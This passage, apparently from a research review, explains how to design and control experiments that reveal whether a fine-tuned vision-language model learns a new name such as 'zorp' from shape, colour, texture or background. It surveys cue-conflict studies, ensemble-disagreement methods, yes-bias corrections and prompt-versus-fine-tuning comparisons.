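These scores can identify a rule based on a single cue, but not one that combines cues. On the zorp grid, a model that learned "three-lobed and blue" scores 0.75 for shape, 0.75 for colour, and 0.5 each for texture and background. A model that learned "three-lobed or blue" gets the same four scores. To distinguish such rules, the experimenter has to keep the answers for each of the sixteen combinations of features, not just the averages.

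Scimeca and colleagues also found a case where their list of cues was too short. They trained networks to sort faces into two classes that differed in age, gender and ethnicity together. The networks labelled new diagonal images with 100% accuracy, but none of the three cues could account for this. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably using an unlabelled property.

With more classes, a single image can distinguish between more rules. Their example has three classes that differ in colour, shape and size. A small blue triangle has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the model's answer indicates which of the three rules it is using. To do this with the zorp's four cues, the experimenter would need four classes, four values of each cue and four invented names.

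She should also change which values define a zorp from run to run. The sixteen combinations form eight pairs of opposites, such as 1111 with 0000 and 1010 with 0101, and either member of a pair can be the zorp, which gives sixteen possible training sets. Suppose a model trained on blue zorps answers "yes" to everything blue. If a second copy, trained on red zorps, answers "yes" to everything red, then both copies are using colour to decide. If the second copy still answers "yes" to blue, its answer has little to do with its training set. Perhaps the model was already inclined to answer "yes" to blue things, or to associate the sound of "zorp" with blue. Other results could be specific to one value. For example, a model might rely on shape when zorps are three-lobed but not when they are square.

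The cues need not all agree perfectly in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, controlled how often a texture matched the class label. If it matches with probability $p$ and there are $K$ equally common classes, the texture carries

$$I = \log_2 K - p\log_2\frac{1}{p} - (1-p)\log_2\frac{K-1}{1-p}$$

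bits of information about the label. With two classes this is 1 bit at $p = 1$, about 0.19 at $p = 0.75$ and zero at $p = 0.5$.

If the experimenter only wants to know about shape, colour and texture, she can put half of the zorps and half of the non-zorps on grass. Training then includes 1110 as a zorp and 0001 as a non-zorp. Of the 26 single cues, conjunctions and disjunctions, only the 11 that leave out the background still fit the training data. She has less to test afterwards, but she can't find out whether the model would have used the background.

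### Cue-conflict images and their problems

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) popularized cue-conflict images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They wanted to know whether convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, recognized objects by shape or by texture. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which keep the shape and remove the texture. The networks did badly, but this may have been because they had only seen photographs. So the researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures into 1,280 images from 16 classes. All four networks they tested had recognized every source picture, so an unrecognizable source could not explain a wrong answer to a mixture.

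People and networks then chose one class for each image. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

Later researchers found several faults in these images and in how they were scored, and an experimenter with zorps could easily make the same mistakes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointed out that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well, so the texture fills the picture while the shape occupies only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that the same networks' apparent preference for shape rose when the background texture was masked out, although the shapes had not changed. The zorp's stripes should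 therefore stay inside its outline.

Geirhos and colleagues' score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, objected that this score hides how often a model recognizes either cue. A model that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also objected to limiting the possible answers to a few classes. When networks could choose from all the classes they had trained on, their answers matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the limited list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the score for the same images is 16% with all the classes and 40% with the limited list.

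Burgert and colleagues recommend removing one cue at a time instead of making two cues conflict. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them to destroy shape. A standard ResNet-50, which had seemed biased towards texture, kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture. It kept only 28% when they shuffled a six-by-six grid of squares, which breaks up local outlines. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

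Images with conflicting cues show which cue the model follows, but it may follow a strong cue even if it would do almost as well without it. Removing a cue shows how much the model relies on it, but also produces pictures unlike any in training. Park and colleagues used both methods, testing on images in which object and texture agreed, images in which they conflicted, images with the texture removed, and images with the object blurred almost beyond recognition. For the zorp, the experimenter could add images of a grey three-lobed object, which is neither blue nor red, and of an empty wooden table. A "yes" to the empty table would suggest that the background alone is enough for the model to give that answer.

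### Three ways of asking

Allen and colleagues prompted VLMs with three tasks from psychology. Researchers can adapt each task to a fine-tuned model by using the training set in place of the examples in the prompt.

In the one-category task, the model is first shown the three like-named objects of one shape and colour described earlier. It is then shown an object that matches only in shape, or only in colour, and is asked whether the name applies. The model answers about each object separately, so it can accept only the shape match, only the colour match, both or neither. Accepting both suggests that either property is enough, and accepting neither suggests that the model requires both. Allen and colleagues' main measure subtracts the share of colour answers from the share of shape answers, which gives zero in both cases. Two of their three models did reject every new object in this task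 when the objects were presented as text descriptions.

In the two-category task, the model learns two names, for example "dax" for a green cube and "fep" for a yellow sphere, and then has to give one of those names to a yellow cube. Its choice shows whether shape or colour has more influence on the name, but can't show that the model requires both, because a model that had learned "green cube" and "yellow sphere" as strict definitions would still have to pick one.

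The odd-one-out task uses no invented names. The model sees three to six objects and picks the odd one out. All but two are alike, say green cubes, and the others are a yellow cube and a green cylinder. If the model picks the cylinder, it has grouped the objects by shape, because the rest are all cubes. If it picks the yellow cube, it has grouped them by colour. The experimenter can give this task before and after fine-tuning. If the model's groupings stay the same but its answers about zorps change, fine-tuning has probably attached the new word to a cue without changing which objects the model treats as alike. Allen and colleagues found that the size and even the direction of a model's bias could depend on the task, so the experimenter should use more than one task.

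She can also vary the training set and keep the test image fixed. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* does this with its red circle test. It trains one copy of the model with the blue circle and another without it, then measures how much less often the first copy calls the red circle a dax. On simple two-dimensional points, this difference was near zero for a linear classifier, which can only learn a simple rule, and high for a classifier built to use similarity. Small neural networks fell in between.

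### Working through the zorp

In the original experiment, where the training set contains only 1111 and 0000, two images are enough to separate the four single-cue rules: 1100, a plain blue three-lobed object on grass, and 1010, a striped red three-lobed object on grass. The last column of the table shows how many of the 26 single cues, conjunctions and disjunctions give the same pair of answers.

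| Answer to 1100 | Answer to 1010 | Single-cue rule that fits | Candidates left of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Shape | 10 |
| Yes | No | Colour | 3 |
| No | Yes | Texture | 3 |
| No | No | Background | 10 |

Suppose the model says "yes" to 1100 and "no" to 1010. An experimenter who considered only single cues would conclude that it learned "blue", but "three-lobed and blue" and "blue or on wood" also fit both answers. To separate these concepts, she shows 0100, a blue square with a plain surface on grass. Of the three, only "three-lobed and blue" fits a "no". If the model says "yes", she shows 0001, a red square with a plain surface on wood. A "yes" then fits "blue or on wood", and a "no" fits "blue".

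If the first two answers are both "yes", the remaining candidates are "three-lobed" and nine disjunctions. One more image, 0111, separates "three-lobed" from the disjunctions. It has every property of a zorp except the shape, so the answer is "no" under "three-lobed" and "yes" under all nine disjunctions. Likewise, after two "no" answers, 0001 separates "on wood" from nine conjunctions.

If she would rather fix the test set in advance, eight images distinguish all 26 candidates. Four images each have only one zorp property (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001), and the other four each lack only one (0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110). In the first group, a single cue or disjunction gives "yes" to every image whose property it mentions and "no" to the rest. A conjunction of two or more properties gives "no" to the whole first group, and in the second group it gives "no" only to images that lack a property it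 requires.

The eight images can also show that her list was incomplete. A model that answers "no" to the whole first group and "yes" to the whole second group fits none of the 26 candidates. It may be counting properties, as a prototype learner would, and answering "yes" when an image has at least two, or at least three, of the four. Its answers to images with two properties, such as 1100, would then show which threshold it uses.

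### Choosing the next image

Information theory gives a way to compare possible test images before showing them. Let $p(h)$ be the probability that the experimenter currently gives to candidate $h$, and $p(\text{yes} \mid x, h)$ the chance of a "yes" to image $x$ if the model learned $h$. The expected information from the answer is

$$I(x) = H\Big(\sum_h p(h)\,p(\text{yes}\mid x,h)\Big) - \sum_h p(h)\,H\big(p(\text{yes}\mid x,h)\big),$$

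$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

$H$ measures, in bits, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the uncertainty about the model's answer, and the second is the part that would remain if the experimenter knew what the model had learned.

If the four single-cue rules are equally likely and the model never makes a mistake, its answer to 1100 gives 1 bit of information, because two of the rules predict "yes". Only one rule predicts "yes" for 1000, so that answer gives 0.81 bits on average. A "yes" to 1000 would identify the rule, but there is a three-in-four chance of a "no", which would leave three possible rules.

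The images that are most informative individually do not always make the most informative set. For single-cue rules, 1100 and 0011 each yield 1 bit on their own, but every rule gives them opposite answers, so 0011 adds nothing after 1100. Testing 1010 after 1100 adds another full bit. The formula accounts for this if the experimenter updates the probabilities after each answer.

*Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) offers some evidence that choosing tests deliberately helps. In the study, models of behaviour fitted to data from deliberately constructed task environments had a smaller worst-case shortfall on held-out environments than models fitted to data from randomly sampled ones. This held whatever the number of environments.

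If a model that follows a rule still answers wrongly 10% of the time, the answer to 1100 yields 0.53 bits instead of 1, and the answer to 1000 yields 0.41. When two equally likely rules disagree on an image, the model's answer favours one of them by 9 to 1. If the answers to three such images all favour the same rule, the odds are $9^3$ to 1, or 729 to 1.

That calculation requires the errors to be independent, which they often aren't. Asking three times about the same photograph adds almost no evidence if the model gives its most probable answer each time. Three different photographs can also share a fault, such as a shade of blue that the encoder treats as grey. Suppose a shared fault has a 5% chance of reversing all three answers, and independent errors bring the total error rate to 10%. Three matching answers then favour one rule by only about 16 to 1. Varying the lighting, viewpoint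 and source of the pictures makes shared faults less likely.

### Finding candidates that nobody listed

These methods start from a list of candidates, but the model may use a property that is not on the list. One way to find such properties is to train several classifiers on the same labels while also training them to disagree about other images.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, demonstrated this on an old story about a network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to detect the weather. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days, and fine-tuned a CLIP image classifier on them. It separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on new pictures without the same link between tanks and brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the training labels.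 To show how the two classifiers differed, they selected the unlabelled pictures on which they disagreed most. A person could tell from the two most extreme pictures that one classifier used brightness and the other used the tank. They reported that the second classifier also sorted the new pictures correctly.

The post showed sample pictures but gave no accuracy figures and did not explain the algorithm. A reader complained that they didn't know what to take from it without technical details, and was told that a paper would follow. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the algorithm to a video game in which the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training. The algorithm produced two hypotheses about the goal, "get the coin" and "go right", and a person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The agent trained on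 the chosen goal got the coin in 71.7% of levels where the coin's position was random, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent. *CoinRun* still called the algorithm proprietary, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published the loss function in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*.

By then other groups had published methods of the same kind. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one classifier normally and then a second that has to fit the same labels but differ from the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. For each unlabelled image they add a penalty for agreement,

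$$A = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities of "yes". If both are 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is about 0.20. A second classifier that used the same cue as the first would agree with it and pay the higher penalty, so training pushes it towards another cue that fits the labels.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that two classifiers can disagree on every unlabelled image and still use the same cue, because one can give the opposite of the other's answers. They therefore train classifiers whose answers are statistically independent, so that knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other. They then ask a person to label the images with the most disagreement and keep the classifier that does best. In one set of experiments where two cues matched perfectly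 in training, 4 such labels gave better results than two fine-tuning methods achieved with 128.

The choice of method for the zorp depends on how often the candidates disagree. Over all sixteen combinations, "three-lobed" and "blue" disagree half the time and are independent, which is the case Lee and colleagues' method assumes. But "three-lobed" and "three-lobed and blue" disagree on only a quarter of the combinations, and they are not independent because every image that fits the second also fits the first. A method that requires independence would tend to miss this pair. Daniels and colleagues' method needs only a minimum rate of disagreement, which the user sets. It trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled images where they already disagree most. In their experiments on six datasets, it did best when the minimum was close to the true rate and worse when the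 minimum was too high.

They also acknowledge that the classifiers may disagree because of features unrelated to the task. For the zorp, one classifier might use shape in every image, while the other uses shape in the training images and the angle of the light elsewhere. A person still has to look at the images and judge which features each classifier uses.

If the unlabelled images are all zorp combinations, the method can't reveal a candidate that differs only on stars or pencil drawings. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) presents a variant that needs no separate set of images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) generates the unlabelled images with a diffusion model and evaluates the classifiers on Scimeca and colleagues' diagonal design.

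These classifiers show only what a network could have learned from the labels, so the experimenter still has to test whether the VLM learned the same thing. A practical way would be to train the classifiers on the output of the VLM's encoder, so that they can use only visual information the VLM also has. She would then show the VLM the images on which the classifiers disagree most and check which classifier's answers it matches.

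### Controls

Even a clear pattern of answers can have causes other than a learned concept. The table lists six controls and the alternative explanation each one tests.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Asks every test question before fine-tuning | The model would have given these answers anyway |
| Shuffled labels | Fine-tunes another copy on the same images with "yes" and "no" assigned at random | Any fine-tuning on these pictures and words has this effect |
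| Unrelated objects | Shows shoes, stars and empty tables | The model says "yes" to nearly everything, or has learned only what non-zorps look like |
| A "neither" answer | Lets the model decline to choose | The model had no preference and the question forced one |
| Several random seeds | Repeats the fine-tuning with different random choices | The result is an accident of one run |
| Artefact check | Tests whether the image generator left traces that affect the answers | The model responds to the editing and not to the cue |

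Shuffled labels work well here because every training image is a 1111 or a 0000. After shuffling, half of each kind has the label "yes", so no cue predicts the label and the model can only memorize individual photographs. If the copy trained on shuffled labels also answers "yes" for blue objects and "no" for red ones, the same answers from the original model are not evidence that it learned the category from colour.

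Burgert and colleagues gave their human participants a "not clear" button, but a VLM trained only on "yes" and "no" may never answer "neither", even when the question offers it. The experimenter can look at the probabilities instead. If the model gives "yes" 0.51 and "no" 0.49 for 1100, it barely favors either answer. She can also ask an open question and compare the probability of "zorp" with that of a familiar name, as Tür and colleagues did with the names they gave in a prompt. If fine-tuning only made the word "zorp" more likely everywhere, its probability will be high for shoes too. Adding shoes to the training set as a third class would make "neither" a natural answer, but it would change the experiment, because learning only what squares look like would no longer be enough.

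A random seed fixes the order of the training images and, in LoRA, the starting values of one of the two small matrices. Scimeca and colleagues trained each of their networks from ten random starts. Fine-tuned models can also differ between seeds, so testing one model on a thousand images gives evidence about only one run. The experimenter should report results for each run separately, because an average of 50% "yes" for 1100 could come from ten models that each answer "yes" half the time, or from five that always answer "yes" and five that always answer "no".

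Comparisons between training sets need a further check, because one model may simply have learned less. Park and colleagues therefore compared classifiers with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test images. One pair, built on the same frozen image encoder, had accuracies of 89.4% and 89.1%. On images where object and texture conflicted, the first classifier identified the object 72.5% of the time and the second only 3.7%. The researchers also repeated an experiment with grey textures to check that colour was not causing the apparent effect of texture, and the result held.

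Image generators make mistakes. Tür and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen images in which a generator had changed properties such as shape, texture or background, and judged 18% of them faulty. If the generator often rounds off the lobes when it turns an object red, then 1011 differs from 1111 in shape as well as colour, and the experimenter will overestimate the importance of colour. One check is to have the generator redraw a 1111 image without changing any cue. If the model's answer switches to "no", the redrawing itself has an effect. Another check is to produce the same combinations of cues another way, such as by photographing painted wooden blocks, and see whether the model's answers stay the same.

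## How models extend a new name given in a prompt

The closest behavioural evidence on how VLMs extend an invented name comes from in-context learning, where the model gets one or more named examples in its prompt and then judges a new object, with no change to its weights. A fine-tuned model may generalize differently, so this evidence can suggest which candidate concepts to expect for the zorp but can't show which one the model has learned.

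### Shape against colour

Allen and colleagues photographed ten toy shapes, such as cones, cubes and pyramids, in four colours and from several angles. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o Mini the one-category, two-category and odd-one-out tasks, with either photographs or descriptions such as "a red cube". Overall, the models generalized by shape more than by colour.

This preference was stronger for photographs than for text. In a regression that allowed for differences between the tasks, the effect appeared in all three models, although the evidence was much weaker for Claude (t = 2.4) than for Gemini (12.5) or GPT-4o Mini (8.8). In the odd-one-out task, however, Claude and GPT-4o Mini relied on shape more when they read descriptions than when they saw photographs, though the difference from the other tasks was statistically significant only for Claude. Gemini showed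 the same reversal with sets of three objects but not with larger sets, and Allen and colleagues could not explain it.

Word order also mattered. All three models relied more on shape after reading "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after reading the same description with the colour first. The one-category task showed no such effect for Claude and GPT-4o Mini, because they rejected every new object in both versions. Allen and colleagues suggest that writers tend to mention what is relevant, so a model may treat the property mentioned first as more important. A photograph, by contrast, shows every visible property, relevant or not. Allen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but anyone who describes a zorp to a model in words should try both "blue and three-lobed" and "three-lobed and blue".

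They also checked whether more varied examples would broaden a name's meaning, as Xu and Tenenbaum's theory predicts for people. When the examples shared a shape but differed in colour, Gemini tended to accept more new objects with that shape. When the examples shared a colour but differed in shape, it relied more on colour. But the answers were noisy, and Gemini accepted surprisingly few new objects when the examples varied in both shape and colour.

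### Ninety objects, changed step by step

The toy shapes varied in only two properties. Tür and colleagues built a much larger collection, the Novel Visual References Dataset (NVRD), with 19,176 images of their 90 familiar, hybrid and wholly new objects. They altered each object in eleven ways, in up to 20 steps of increasing strength. Five changes (noise, scale, pixelation, compression and colour) affect only the surface of the picture. The other six replace the texture, replace the background, make the drawing style cruder, deform the shape, add parts or remove parts.

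They measured in three ways whether a model extends the name to an altered object:

- **Naming.** The prompt contains the original image with its invented name, four similar-looking images with ordinary one-word captions, and the altered image with a blank to fill in. The measure is how often the model writes the invented name.
- **Log-probability.** The prompt is the same, but the researchers supply the invented name and calculate how probable the model finds it. They could do this only for the three open models, Qwen2-VL, Idefics3 and Molmo2.
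- **Rating.** The model sees only the original and the altered image, and rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether both could have the invented name.

All the invented names had three tokens. If the model gives them the probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it, the second measure is

$$\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \log p_3}{3}.$$

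The measures can disagree because they test different things. Suppose "blomwich" is three tokens long, and a model shown an altered chair gives its first token a probability of 0.3 and "chair" 0.5. The model always writes its most probable token, so it answers "chair". If a further change to the picture lowers the 0.3 to 0.03, the model still answers "chair" and the naming score stays the same. But the average log-probability of the three tokens falls from −0.47 to −1.24 if the other two stay at 0.9 each. A rating is a less demanding test than either, because a model can agree that "blomwich" would be acceptable while preferring "chair".

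The next table shows how closely each model's naming agreed with its ratings, and how closely its ratings matched people's. Both columns give Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and equal 1 when the two orders are identical.

| Model | Naming and rating | Model's and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Idefics3 8B | 0.36 | 0.74 |
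| Molmo2 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.29 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o Mini's ratings were the closest to people's, but they were the worst predictor of when the model would use the name, so an experimenter could learn little from the ratings alone about what it calls things.

### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

The models used invented names least for familiar things, and the open models' log-probabilities for these were also low at every step. The models used invented names slightly more for hybrids with a known shape and a strange texture, such as a lion with feathers, than for blends of two shapes. Competition from the other captions also affected how often a model used the invented name. Qwen2-VL used it 6 to 10% more when Tür and colleagues replaced the four similar-looking images with random ones or ones of similar colour.

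Children behave in a similar way, a tendency that psychologists call mutual exclusivity: they assume that a thing has one name, so a new word probably belongs to something they can't yet name. But VLMs don't reliably do this when they have to find the object themselves. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, placed familiar toys and an unfamiliar object in computer-generated rooms and asked six models "Where is the dax?" They scored each model by

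$$\frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{known}}}{p_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{known}}},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{known}}$ are the probabilities of choosing the unfamiliar object and a familiar one, counting only cases where the model had recognized the familiar objects. With one familiar toy in the room, the scores ranged from 0.47 to −0.11, and three of the six were positive. With two, only one was positive, at 0.05. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model choosing at random among three objects would score −0.33, but four of the six scored below even that. Listing the objects' names in the prompt raised every model's score. The low use of new names for familiar things in NVRD may therefore come from competition between two words for the same picture, without any general assumption that each thing has one name.

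### Which changes people and models accept

Thirty people rated 800 of the NVRD image pairs on the same seven-point scale, with three people rating each pair. They gave the lowest ratings to objects with added or missing parts, followed by deformed shapes and cruder drawing styles. The models' ratings followed the same order. Even the first step of a change to shape or parts lowered the models' ratings to about 6, and the strongest steps of part removal lowered them to between 1 and 2. Changes of size and colour left most models' ratings close to 7, but Molmo2's fell below 5 for colour changes. Molmo2 and GPT-4o Mini were also somewhat sensitive to texture.

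A prompted model that behaved this way with zorps would readily accept 1011, which differs from the training zorps only in colour, and 1110, which differs only in background. It would be less likely to accept 0111, which has the wrong shape. But this comparison depends on the size of the changes. Ten steps of colour change are not necessarily equivalent to ten steps of deformation, and a stronger recolouring might have had a larger effect.

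The correlations with people's ratings were computed from 56 averages, one for each combination of seven kinds of change and eight strengths. They were less consistent within a single kind of change. For GPT-4o Mini, the correlation was 0.93 for part removal but 0.25 for changes of background. A rank correlation also ignores the level of the ratings, so it would still be 1 if a model rated every image two points higher than people did.

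By the tenth step of part removal or shape deformation, however, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the final step, people also rated new objects two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings hardly depended on familiarity. People may rate new objects lower because they know many ways a chair can vary and still be a chair, but have seen only one example of a new object. Tür and colleagues suggest that people also think of familiar kinds as having an identity that survives changes in appearance.

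Tür and colleagues judged 18% of the checked images faulty because the generator had either failed to make the intended change or made another as well, such as removing one part while adding another. The sample was 100 images, so the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 27%. The generator made most of the shape and part edits to images it had already edited, so an accidental extra leg could remain in every later image. If each step had an independent 18% chance of a fault, only 14% of sequences would complete ten steps without one. These faults make the comparison between kinds of change less reliable, but they can't easily explain why models gave higher ratings than people, since both saw the same pictures.

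### Over-extension or a habit of agreeing

The high ratings might mean that the models had formed broad concepts, or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked. To check, Tür and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same invented name. Its most common answer was 3, "somewhat disagree", but in 30% of cases it answered 6, "agree". Human participants had also seen unrelated pairs, as attention checks, and all of them answered "disagree" or "strongly disagree" every time.

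This makes Qwen2-VL's high ratings much weaker evidence of a broad concept. Suppose a model rates 60% of badly deformed daxes a 6. If it also rates 30% of unrelated objects a 6, that rating is only twice as likely for a deformed dax as for an unrelated object. If it gave that rating to only 5% of unrelated objects, the rating would be twelve times as likely for a deformed dax.

But a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole pattern, because most of the 6s came when the second picture showed a wholly new object. A model may reject "dax" for a chair because it already has a word for chairs, and have no such reason to reject it for another unfamiliar object. Shoes and stars are therefore too easy a control for the zorp, and the test should also include unfamiliar objects that look nothing like one. Tür and colleagues ran their control on only one of their five models, so we don't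 know how much agreement inflated the other four models' ratings.

Other work shows that VLMs of that period commonly tend to say "yes". *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" even when the right answer was "no". Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" more than 90% of the time on three sets of questions for which "yes" was right only about half the time. They reduced this tendency considerably by moving attention in the model's last eight layers from the tokens before the image, mainly the standing instructions, to the image and the question. Moving all of that attention to the question helped even more than moving it all to the image, so the problem was more than too little attention to the image.

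Text-only language models can have the opposite bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models in English, German and Polish and found a tendency to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the direction of the bias depends on the model, and current models still have extreme preferences for one answer. An experimenter therefore has to measure the bias in the model she is testing.

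One common correction is to ask the question with no relevant content, for example about a plain grey picture, and to subtract the result:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{no}\mid x)} \;-\; \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid \text{grey})}{P(\text{no}\mid \text{grey})}.$$

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for a red zorp and 0.9 for the grey picture, the corrected value is −0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31. The model still answers "yes" for the zorp, but is less likely to do so than for the grey picture. The correction removes a constant preference for "yes" but not a tendency to accept any strange object, so the unfamiliar controls are still necessary.

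### Shape against texture, and the effect of the prompt

A model that prefers shape to colour may not prefer shape to texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested many VLMs on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. The objects and their names are familiar, so the results show which cue a model uses to recognise objects, not how it extends a new word. When the models chose from a list and picked either the shape or the texture, they picked the shape 53 to 74% of the time. That is higher than for any network that Geirhos and colleagues tested, but well below the 96% for people.

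The language model affected the balance between shape and texture. The share of shape answers from VLMs often differed from that of their own vision encoders, and was up to 9.5 points lower or 7.4 points higher. The final answer also did not show all the information the encoder had supplied. Three models whose probabilities the researchers could read put nearly all the probability on one cue, and in LLaVA-NeXT 7B the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture only 17.7% of the time. A confident "yes" for a zorp with conflicting cues is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to detect the other cue.

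Prompts could only partly shift the models' preference for shape over texture. Asking about texture, or using prompts optimized by another language model, moved the share of shape answers as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Texture prompts usually made more difference than shape prompts, since the models already leaned towards shape. The search for optimized prompts used the test images, so the results don't show whether those prompts would work on other images. Instructions had a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, the participants still chose it about 70% of the time.

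The images may also exaggerate the preference for shape. Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the shape and texture in each image. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. A model might therefore choose the shape because the texture is hard to recognize.

### Newer models

These experiments used models well behind today's. Nobody appears to have rerun the tests of Allen and colleagues or Tür and colleagues on current models, but two papers from November 2026 cover related tasks. Ogata and colleagues showed models one member of a new category and a few non-members, and told them that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the category. The non-members ruled out two of these three possibilities. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on members and on non-members. Guessing scores 50%.

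| Model | Shape defines it | Texture defines it | Pattern defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94% | 91% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 44% | 61% | 51% |

Here the examples determine the right answer, so the scores measure how well a model follows evidence, not which cue it defaults to when the evidence is ambiguous. Shape was easiest for the larger models, but the two best also did well on texture. Even if those two have a shape bias, they can evidently override it when the examples contradict it. Qwen3-VL 4B did better with texture than with shape, so it isn't safe to assume that every VLM favours shape.

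In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) again used familiar objects, but with newer open models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. They tested seven conflicts, such as two pictures side by side or a word written across a picture of something else, but did not test shape against texture. A direct request now overrode some preferences. Gemma-4-12B followed the written word in 6.6% of its answers under a neutral prompt and 98.7% under one that asked for the text. Prompting had little effect on other preferences. When an image's red, green and blue channels each contained a different object, the best prompts raised the share of answers for the chosen channel by less than nine percentage points.

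Five worked examples in the prompt almost never had the intended effect. With Gemma-4-E4B, the share of bottom answers rose by 44 points whether the correct answer in the examples was always the bottom picture or always the top one. For some cues, the models didn't detect the pattern in the examples, while for others they could state it but didn't apply it. When the examples always followed the written word, the models stated that rule in 74 to 100% of their explanations but followed it in only 3 to 35% of their answers.

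## What fine-tuning teaches, and what earlier training decides

Tür and colleagues chose prompting because it is closer to how adults learn a name without repeated exposure and instruction. Fine-tuning consists of such repetition. Several studies have compared how models generalize from information learned in training and from information in their prompts.

### Rules in the weights, examples in the prompt

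Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, compared the two kinds of learning in small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. They trained the networks from scratch on artificial stimuli, each made of two strings of 32 numbers that stood for two features. Neither feature therefore had an advantage from earlier training.

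The test has the same structure as the one with the red circle and the dax. The network learns one label for AX and AW and another for BW, then has to label BX. A rule learner gives BX the same label as BW, and an exemplar learner splits its answers evenly between the two labels.

Some networks learned these labels through training, which stored them in the weights, and these networks followed the rule completely. Other networks first practised learning from examples in their input, with labels that changed from one sequence to the next, and then met AX, AW and BW only as examples in the input. These networks split their answers evenly. The practice had not favoured either strategy, since both worked equally well on it. When the researchers changed the practice so that only the rule worked, the networks also followed the rule when learning from examples in the input.

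Large language models fall in between. Chan and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model prompts with colour words, shape words and nonsense labels, and it partly followed the rule. A 7-billion-parameter model followed it less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly at all. They did not test what these models learn in their weights, because that would have required large-scale retraining. Their result therefore gives reason to doubt that prompt results carry over to a fine-tuned VLM, but it doesn't predict what the VLM will do.

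An experimenter can check this on her own model with three kinds of image that share the same texture and background. Blue three-lobed objects are labelled as zorps, while blue squares and red squares are labelled as non-zorps. She shows the zorps twice as often as each kind of non-zorp, as Chan and colleagues did, so that both answers are equally common. She fine-tunes one copy of the model on these images and puts the same images in the prompt of an untuned copy. Then she shows both copies a red three-lobed object. A model that follows the rule that three-lobed objects are zorps answers "yes", while one that compares the object with the examples is about equally likely to answer "yes" or "no".

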